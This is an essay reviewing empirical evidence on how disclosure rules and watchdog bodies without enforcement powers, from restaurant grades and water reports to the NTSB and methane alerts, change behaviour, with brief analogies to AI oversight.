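Los Angeles County had inspected and scored its restaurants for years before January 1998, when it began giving them cards with a large A, B or C to display. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and 20% fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Very few other disclosure policies had evidence of such a large health benefit. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and officials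 or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates that researchers could identify.

Jin and Leslie arrived at the 20% estimate by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders that clean kitchens should not affect. If the grades worked, food-borne illness should have fallen more in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and the other disorders should not have shown the same drop.

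Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, initially trusted this result. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that hospital cases there were too few and too erratic for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected hospital records going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

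The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the years before the grades. Investigators traced much of it to one large egg ranch. Cases then fell sharply, probably in large part because egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades, they found an "effect" just as large as the one in Los Angeles.

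They also found a statistical error. The original model assumed that food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-borne illnesses were falling there while the other disorders were rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the benefit disappeared. When they compared it with the whole state, the corrected model still showed a fall, though a smaller one, until they added campylobacter, another very common food-borne infection, to the list of illnesses.

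Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They showed that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have affected neighbouring areas, but Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect and found no significant sign of it. The regional outbreak seems the better explanation, because it accounts for the timing and for the steep fall in Orange County.

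Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, that scores rose and that customers responded, so the evidence for those still stands. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group run by Fung and his co-authors, reports that 58% of restaurants in the county had an A when the programme began and 83% had one by 2003. Some of the increase may reflect generous marking, since an inspector who withholds an A now visibly harms the business. The cards were cheap, but the system also relied on expensive inspections, about 75,000 of them in 2003.

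A later experiment supports the finding on customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing San Francisco's restaurant scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second. The city had already been publishing the scores, so the change came from showing them where people were choosing a restaurant.

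### Drinking water

Households can't usually change their water supplier, so a water utility has little commercial reason to fear bad publicity. In 1996 Congress nevertheless made American utilities send their customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of the drinking water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger utilities, which had to mail the report to each customer, committed 30–44% fewer violations as a result. The Transparency Policy Project puts the fall in severe health violations at 40–57%.

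One state could be unusual, so Bennear and Olmstead later joined Jonathan Baker in a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). They matched similar water systems and compared how their violations changed between 1990 and 2001. Disclosure again reduced health-based violations. They found no evidence that utilities improved what the public could see while letting other standards slip, a side effect that critics of publicity often predict.

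Lost customers can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are political pressure and embarrassment. Local governments own many utilities, and their leaders may worry about voters who receive a letter about contaminated water. Or managers may dislike sending such a letter. If political pressure were the main cause, the effects might be stronger where residents are more politically active or better off, but Baker and colleagues found no differences by customers' demographic or political characteristics. This makes embarrassment somewhat more plausible, but political pressure could still be the cause if it works in much the same way everywhere.

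The main doubt is whether the violation data are accurate. Utilities test their own water and report to a state agency, which passes violations on to the EPA. In 2011 the GAO, Congress's auditor, analysed EPA audits in 14 states and estimated that those states had failed to report, or had misreported, about a quarter of health-based violations. Missed violations distort the estimates only if disclosure changed how often violations were missed. If the duty to inform customers made utilities or states more reluctant to record violations, some of the measured improvement would not be real.

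Violating the standards was already illegal before 1996, so the annual reports gave utilities an extra reason to obey the regulator rather than replacing it.

### Mine safety

The mining study comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity, because it concerns facts that were already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC, the stock market regulator, to include their safety records in the reports they file with it. The same records were already on the federal mine safety agency's website. Other mines had the same inspectors and safety law, so they could serve as a comparison.

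Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this difference to estimate the effect. They examined 151 SEC-registered mine owners, according to *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a summary by the legal scholar Karen Woody. Relative to other mines, these owners' mines received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection, and their injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies spent time on safety and did not merely tidy up their paperwork.

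Copying a mine's public safety record into a financial report may make the mine safer because investors read financial reports, and few of them had been searching the safety agency's website. Inspectors issue imminent danger orders to clear workers out of a dangerous part of a mine. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that when a company disclosed one of these orders, its value fell by 0.39% on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Evidence from mutual funds' holdings also suggested that investors had become more aware of safety records. Executives who had to put the citations in their own filings may also have paid more attention to them, and the study can't fully separate this effect from that of investor awareness.

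Some of the improvement may be due to stricter enforcement rather than publicity. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men, and regulators became stricter at about the time the new duty began. The comparison allows for this if they became equally strict with both groups of mines. But Upper Big Branch's owner was a listed company, and officials may have then watched other listed companies more closely. The citations themselves are hard for a company to manipulate, because federal inspectors write them.

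### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after bypass surgery at each hospital and under each surgeon. Supporters hoped patients would choose the best surgeons and other surgeons would try to improve. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains that sceptics feared surgeons would turn away the sickest patients.

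The states tried to prevent this by adjusting the figures for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient has information that a formula leaves out. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 5% chance of dying and the surgeon thinks it is 20%. If the surgeon is right, operating on many such patients would produce four times as many deaths as the formula predicts. Refusing them protects the surgeon's report-card score, even if an operation is their best chance.

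Researchers can detect such refusals only by following everyone who might need surgery, because results for the patients who get it will look better when surgeons avoid the worst cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) did this with national data on elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, and compared the two states with others. It found that patients and hospitals were better matched under the report cards. But according to the University of Bristol's summary of the results, hospitals offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, the paper found that the report cards led to more spending on care and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

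Patients put little direct pressure on the hospitals. Fung and colleagues judged that the report cards took a lot of effort to find and understand, and that most patients did not use them when choosing where to have surgery. Surgeons still cared about their scores, perhaps because colleagues and journalists could see them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from this and later research that when report cards are public, surgeons both provide better care and avoid difficult patients. The pressure that makes surgeons improve also gives them a reason to avoid risky patients, so stronger publicity would not have solved the problem.

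In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Phillip Leslie warned of a similar problem if anyone copied his restaurant example in health insurance. Health plans might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not ideal for patients. The risk is greatest where a firm can choose its cases or its tests, whereas a restaurant can't choose which surfaces the inspector will check.

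### Does anyone read disclosures?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest argument against disclosure laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they surveyed warnings, consent forms, loan documents and contract terms, and called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure".

They think the method requires too much of three groups. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, firms have to present it honestly and clearly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Many people don't want to make complicated decisions about mortgages or medicine, and lack the background to do so. Simpler forms help less than reformers hope, because the subject remains complicated. Even if each disclosure were useful, people receive too many to read them all. Legislators keep adding more because a disclosure law looks like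 action, costs the government little and provokes less opposition than a ban.

Ho and colleagues note that even these critics once treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an example of effective simplification, though they later doubted the 20% figure. The reanalysis therefore strengthens the critics' case.

Their argument is persuasive about a patient with a consent form or a borrower with a pile of loan documents, but less so where publicity doesn't depend on ordinary readers. Most people probably never read their water report, yet violations fell. The audience for the mining records was investors, who have money at stake and can pay analysts. Mortgage data influenced banks through community groups and regulators. A disclosure law that fails to educate the public may still change a firm's behaviour if a few competent readers can do something the firm dislikes.

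Fung and colleagues share some of this scepticism. They found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and that those that lasted were supported by organised groups of users. A fixed list of required facts, like a fixed list of tests for AI models, becomes less useful as firms learn to satisfy the rule at the lowest cost and new risks appear.

### Where publicity worked

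| Disclosure | Who produced the figures | Who could respond | Legal power over the conduct itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | The plants | Investors, press, residents | Limits on some releases | Share prices fell; reported releases fell, cause uncertain |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Inspectors could close a restaurant | Scores rose; no reliable evidence of less illness |
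| Water reports | The utilities, under state supervision | Residents, local officials | Orders and fines | 30–44% fewer violations at larger Massachusetts utilities |
| Mine safety records | Federal inspectors; mines for injuries | Investors | Fines and closure orders | About 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries |
| Surgery report cards | Hospitals, with state adjustments | Patients, other doctors | Little over a surgeon's choice of patients | Better matching, but worse health for sicker patients |

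The most convincing improvements came where a firm could not easily improve its figures without improving its actual performance. A mine had to satisfy a government inspector to reduce its citations. In contrast, a chemical plant could improve its figures by changing how it estimated them, and a surgeon could do so by refusing a patient. Who produces the figures seems to matter at least as much as who reads them, although the water utilities improved while testing their own water.

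The firms could also make the required changes without giving up their business. Utilities can test and treat water more carefully, and mines can repair equipment and train staff. None of the studies tested whether publicity would make a company abandon its most profitable product. Researchers measured stock market losses of a few million dollars for a typical company, which suggests that it often would not. An AI developer may expect to earn billions from a new model, so bad publicity would have to cost it far more than a few million dollars to justify a long delay.

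Regular reporting also helped. Water customers receive a report every year and listed mine owners file with the SEC every quarter, so a firm that improves can expect people to notice fairly soon. A single scandal gives a firm less reason to improve, because journalists may have moved on before it has fixed the problem.

Legal power was in the background of every case. In the mining study, both groups of companies faced the same inspectors and fines, so the 11% measures what publicity added to enforcement, not what it would achieve alone. The inspectors also supplied much of the information, since mine owners would have had no citations to disclose without them. The toxic release inventory relied least on other legal powers, but researchers have had the most trouble showing that firms really changed in that case.

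## What have watchers without powers achieved?

Some bodies measure or investigate others but cannot order anyone to change. In the United States, one such body investigates transport accidents and another collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes. American embassies have published air-quality readings in foreign cities, the United Nations alerts governments to methane leaks, and a worldwide network of sensors detects nuclear tests. Their records differ greatly. Recipients accept about four in five of the accident investigators' recommendations, but almost nine in ten methane alerts go unanswered.

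### Accident investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could freely criticise the department's regulators. Its investigators can take custody of wreckage, read flight recorders, search company records and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce. The airline and the manufacturer help investigate because they know the equipment, but the Board alone decides the probable cause. It then publishes its findings and recommends changes to whoever could prevent a repeat.

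Nobody has to follow an NTSB recommendation, but the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The Board grades the answer as acceptable or unacceptable and publishes the grade. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the Board monitors each recommendation until it can close it, which usually takes several years.

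The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The figures vary so little that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, later reported that the Board had issued more than 14,900 recommendations in its first 52 years and that recipients had acted on over 80% of them.

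The rate somewhat overstates the Board's influence. It counts a recommendation as accepted while the recipient is still carrying out an acceptable plan, and leaves out recommendations that became obsolete. A new paragraph in a manual counts as much as a new device in every aircraft. Some recipients would have made the change anyway, and the Board may avoid proposing changes that nobody would make.

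The response to one accident shows how much the cost of a remedy matters. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off part of a river route while jets used a nearby runway. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a collision. That would mean buying and installing equipment across a large fleet, and as of September 2026 the FAA had not agreed to require it. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 answers to its recommendations about the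 accident.

Another expensive recommendation took about half a century to carry out. In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The Board then urged railway regulators to look into systems that stop a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Railways objected to the cost, and regulators did not require the systems nationwide. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress ordered automatic systems on the main passenger lines and certain freight lines, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020. By then the Board had investigated about 150 accidents that such systems could have prevented, in which around 300 people died.

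The Board's work gave Congress a remedy to adopt after Chatsworth, whereas Congress had to improvise after the Moselle steamboat explosion. But for almost 40 years, sound evidence and repeated publicity did not outweigh the cost of the equipment.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Investigators learn from accidents. A near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not, is harder to learn from because there is often no wreckage and no witness except the people who made the mistake. In December 1974, pilots and air traffic controllers misunderstood each other, and a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), the US space agency, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no established way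 to warn other airlines.

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots. Pilots had good reason to stay silent, because the FAA can suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union said someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

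The system protects pilots in two ways. NASA's staff remove names, companies and other identifying details before they add a report to the public database. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, though it passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities without hiding the reporter's identity. The FAA also grants what it calls limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The mistake must also have been unintentional and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years.

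Immunity makes a report a kind of insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days:

| Pilot's choice | Expected suspension |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10% × 60 = 6 days |
| Confess to the FAA without immunity | Up to 60 days |
| Report to NASA and qualify for immunity | 0 days |

Confidentiality alone would give the pilot no reason to report rather than stay silent, but immunity gives a reason even to a pilot who doesn't care about other people's safety.

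NASA received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and has received over two million in all. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to those who could fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, but it can't make them act. By September 2017 it had sent over 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 230 reports, according to NASA (2017).

The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme's reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule. The FAA adopted this rule in 1981 to stop crews from chatting or doing unrelated tasks during take-off, landing and other critical stages of a flight. The reports were probably not the only cause, because the NTSB had blamed distracting conversation for a fatal crash in 1974.

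Voluntary reports help to find hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an encyclopaedia article, warns against treating the database as a statistically valid sample. Twice as many reports about one airport could mean that it is twice as dangerous, or that its pilots know more about the programme. It is also hard to count the crashes the programme prevented, because American flying became safer for many reasons at once. The best evidence for having a body without enforcement powers collect the reports is that pilots sent the FAA nothing when it asked for reports itself. Anyone who sets up AI incident reporting will also have to decide whether the body that receives reports should be able to punish people for what they admit.

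### Air monitors at US embassies

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air-pollution monitor and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can damage the lungs and heart. Beijing's official reports did not include these particles at the time. The embassy had no authority over Chinese polluters and named none of them. In 2012 a Chinese vice-minister for the environment told foreign embassies to stop publishing such readings, but China also began publishing its own fine-particle measurements that year.

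American diplomats later installed monitors in dozens of other cities. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, evaluated the programme at more than 40 diplomatic sites. Most of the cities had had poor monitoring before, so the two economists used satellite-based estimates of pollution from before and after the embassies began publishing. They compared changes in cities that got a monitor with changes in cities that did not. The monitors led to a fall in fine particles of about 2–4 micrograms per cubic metre, where the World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5. The University of Queensland (2022), where La Nauze worked, put the health benefit for the median city at A$171 million a year.

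The fall has several other possible explanations. Diplomats may have chosen cities where pollution was already a political issue and officials were about to act. Pollution may also have been unusually high when a monitor arrived, and then returned to normal. Or a government may have introduced an unrelated clean-air policy at about the same time, as China did with a national campaign in 2013. Checking that the two groups of cities had similar trends beforehand makes the first two explanations less likely, but it can't rule out a policy that coincided with the monitor's arrival. Since the monitors arrived in different years across 36 countries, a single national policy could not explain the whole result.

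The study provides better evidence of what happened to the air than of why it happened. An outside researcher quoted by Schoenberger thought public awareness had presumably prompted local officials to act. That seems likely, because residents who buy masks or stay indoors protect themselves without making the outdoor air cleaner. Someone had to cut emissions from traffic, factories or heating, and local and national governments had the power to make that happen.

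The readings were credible partly because the host government could not edit them. Independent measurements can also expose false official ones, as they did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. But the monitoring programme depended on its sponsor, the State Department, which stopped sharing the readings in March 2025, citing its budget. Schoenberger notes that the programme paid for itself, because cleaner air reduced the hardship pay the department owed its diplomats.

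### Methane alerts

Methane warms the climate about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years, but stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, so stopping large leaks helps quickly. In 2023 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System to find such leaks from space. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) describes how it works:

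1. More than 30 satellite instruments supply images of oil and gas sites, and more recently of coal mines and waste dumps.
2. AI models search the images for plumes of methane.
3. An analyst checks every plume that the models flag.
4. UNEP notifies the government and the company, and asks them to investigate and act.

UNEP can't enter a site, demand an explanation or fine anyone. UNEP (2026) reported in June that it had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries and that only 13% had received a response. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025) had put the response rate at 12%, up from 1% the year before. An alert counts as answered once someone investigates it and sends information back, even if nothing is repaired.

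Confirmed repairs are rarer. In *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) counted over 1,500 oil and gas sources that UNEP had reported to governments and companies. UNEP had received an explanation for just over 170 and confirmed lasting fixes at nearly 25, fewer than 2% of the total. By November 2026, it had confirmed fixes at 46 sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

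These low figures somewhat overstate the neglect. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues found that most of the plumes they had explanations for came from brief, permitted releases, such as planned work or emergency venting, so there may have been nothing left to repair when an alert arrived. Other sources needed months or years of work. But the explanations came from the minority who replied, and companies whose negligence caused a leak may be less willing to reply.

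The alerts can work very well when someone acts on them. In Algeria, one alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak, with a short-term climate benefit equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year. Ten countries had responded to at least 80% of their alerts by June 2026. The response rate for the United States was 2%, according to a UNEP figure cited by the campaign group Earthworks.

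California's regulator, by contrast, can enforce methane rules. Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026) reports that the state's satellite programme has helped to stop 50 large leaks, 20 at oil and gas sites and 30 at landfills, which is more than UNEP has confirmed worldwide. The two programmes notify different numbers of operators, so these totals are not success rates, and California's officials can check a local repair more easily than UNEP can check one in Kazakhstan. Still, the satellites and methods are similar, so better detection is unlikely to explain the difference.

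*New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) describes an intermediate case. Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that works with California's regulator, sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies in 13 American states, and about half of the recipients responded. Its head attributed the missing responses partly to differences in states' incentives and penalties, and partly to a lack of staff. The federal government now plans to drop its requirement that oil and gas companies investigate certain third-party reports of large leaks. If companies then respond less often to equally good evidence, that will further suggest that the requirement mattered.

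### Detecting nuclear tests without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine are missing. They include the United States and China, which never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. An organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the treaty's monitoring network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. The treaty's signatories pay roughly $130 million a year for it.

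The stations use four methods. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of these will also test for radioactive gases. Underground explosions and earthquakes usually produce different patterns of waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other. Vibrations can't show whether a large explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radioactive xenon in the air can if enough of it escapes from underground.

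North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The explosion was less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but more than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

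The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization sends its data to every country that has signed the treaty, and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. It can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The UN Security Council does have legal power, and imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test, but North Korea carried out five more.

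The network has therefore been very good at detecting tests, but there is little evidence that it prevents them. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all carried out their last announced tests by the end of 1996, before most of the stations existed. Monitoring may have helped to keep them from resuming, because a government that trusts the network has less reason to fear that a rival is testing in secret. That reassurance is limited, because the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of conventional explosive or more and could miss a much smaller test.

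### What separates success from neglect

| Body | What it can observe | What it can demand | Whom it tells | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Wreckage, recorders, company records | Evidence, and written answers from the Department of Transportation | Regulators, companies, Congress, the public | Recipients accept about 80% of recommendations |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | What people choose to report | Nothing | FAA, industry, the public, without names | Over two million reports; over 6,350 alerts by 2017 |
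| Embassy monitors | Air at the embassy | Nothing | Anyone online | Fine particles fell by 2–4 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Methane alerts | Large plumes | Nothing | Governments and companies | 13% of alerts answered; 46 sources fixed |
| Nuclear test network | Explosions above a certain size | Nothing until the treaty is in force | Governments that signed the treaty | Detected all six North Korean tests, but did not stop them |

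All five bodies use methods that outsiders have good reason to trust, so a trusted method can't explain why some achieved more than others. A monitoring body still needs one, because a company that can plausibly dispute a measurement has an easy excuse for ignoring it.

Naming a culprit helps when the watcher has its own evidence. UNEP can send a methane alert to a specific operator, and the alert in Algeria led to a repair. NASA relies on pilots' own reports and can't name them, because they would stop reporting. The embassy monitors didn't identify polluters, but residents knew which governments were responsible for their air. Monitoring seems to work when somebody clearly has the job of fixing the problem, whether or not the public learns who caused it.

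A cheap remedy makes action more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The authorities quickly moved helicopters away from jets in Washington, but resisted expensive equipment for aircraft and trains. UNEP says many large methane leaks need only simple repairs at little or no cost, but most of its alerts still go unanswered.

The most important difference is probably whether the findings reach someone who has the power to act and wants to use it. The FAA can order airlines to make a change, and the city governments that read the embassy's figures could restrict traffic and factories. Many governments that receive methane alerts have similar powers over oil companies but show little interest in using them. North Korea's government controlled its own tests, and foreign sanctions did not persuade it to stop. Five bodies that differ in many other ways are too few to prove this explanation, but it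 also fits the contrast between California and the rest of the world.

Access to evidence could be a greater obstacle for AI, where developers control most of it. A satellite operator doesn't need an oil company's permission to photograph its wells, and an earthquake sensor in another country can record a nuclear explosion. Researchers can similarly test an AI model that is already on sale, but to test an unreleased model they would need something like an accident investigator's legal right to read the flight recorder.

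### Is there really no enforcement behind them?

The FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into an order grounding aircraft until their owners make a repair. Airlines and manufacturers know this when they decide whether to accept a recommendation voluntarily, so we can't infer from the 80% acceptance rate how they would treat a Board with no regulator behind it. The Board also has some legal power of its own, since it can issue subpoenas and hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties.

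NASA's reporting system relies on enforcement in a less obvious way. Pilots benefit from immunity only because the FAA can otherwise suspend their licences. Without that incentive, some pilots would still report hazards out of concern for safety. A developer that faces no penalty for an AI incident would likewise gain nothing from immunity.

The Board shows that a watcher can persuade a regulator, but it cannot force the FAA to act. When the FAA refuses a recommendation, as it has with ADS-B In, the Board can only publish its objection and appeal to Congress. In July 2026 the Board's chair was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over rival safety bills, according to Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026).

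Air monitors at US embassies come closest to success without enforcement, because the United States had no legal power over the polluters and threatened no penalty. But the air probably improved because governments used their own powers over them.

Separating the watcher from the enforcer can also improve the evidence. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA gave the reporting system to NASA for this reason. US law similarly bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives manufacturers one less reason to fear cooperating with investigators, although victims can still sue using the underlying facts.

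## How much enforcement does monitoring need?

Most monitoring bodies without enforcement powers depend on others to compel or punish. Researchers have tested how much of that power is necessary by comparing firms and officials who faced different risks of detection or different consequences. Their results suggest that rare punishment can work if the threat is believable, but even harsh penalties do little when the authority has bad information.

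### Detection times penalty

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated breaking a rule as a gamble. A firm compares what it would save by breaking the rule with the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. This is the inequality for publicity again, with a legal penalty in place of lost business. An authority that detects a violation may still do nothing about it, so it helps to split the chance in two:

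expected penalty = *p* × *r* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the violation, *r* is the chance that the authority then punishes it, and *F* is what the punishment costs the firm. Suppose that obeying the rule costs $300,000:

| Situation | *p* | *r* | *F* | Expected penalty | Does obeying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inspections | 10% | 50% | $4 million | $200,000 | No |
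| Twice as many inspections | 20% | 50% | $4 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Constant monitoring, rare punishment | 100% | 2% | $4 million | $80,000 | No |
| Huge fine, almost no detection | 1% | 50% | $40 million | $200,000 | No |

Officials and judges hesitate to ruin a firm over one violation, so raising *F* can lower *r*. This can limit how much money a government saves by inspecting rarely and fining heavily.

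### More inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution standards and badly polluted rivers. Its pollution control board can close a plant or have its electricity cut off. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment conducted with the board at 960 plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The plants inspected more often complied only slightly better.

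Duflo and colleagues suspected that the explanation was poor targeting rather than weak penalties. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose for itself. When free to choose, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections targeted this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

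The extra visits raised *p* mostly at plants where *r* was low. According to the board's records, when a plant exceeded a standard by less than half, under 10% of the board's actions were closure notices or power cuts, and most of the rest were letters and citations. When a plant exceeded a standard more than tenfold, over 70% of the actions were closure notices or power cuts.

The threefold figure comes from a simulation. The experiment did not vary the penalties, so it can't show what doubling inspections would have achieved if the board had also punished moderate polluters.

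### Who chooses the auditor

The board also received yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Some audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, which suggests that the auditors had not taken all of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

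- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The reform cut these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

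Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear closure, made almost all the reductions. The share of readings that met the standards did not rise significantly. More truthful reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only where they could lead to a severe penalty.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

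The board had the same formal penalties in both experiments. It could already close plants but lacked reliable evidence about which ones deserved it. Better information gave it more influence than extra visits to randomly chosen plants did.

### Road money in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether officials or ordinary citizens monitor spending better in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Before work began, he told randomly chosen villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. Elsewhere the chance was about 4%. Independently of the audits, he arranged for some villages to receive hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders had to account for their spending. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms.

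To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and surveyed local prices and wages. They compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the money was missing. A guaranteed audit reduced this by about eight percentage points.

The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%. They reduced missing wages, but did not significantly reduce the total amount missing. Labourers had a personal reason to make sure they received their pay, while anyone who counted truckloads of gravel would have been doing unpaid work that benefited the whole village.

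Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, which did not prove theft. But the auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, where officials could face shame and angry voters. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, a guaranteed audit reduced the missing share to about 6%.

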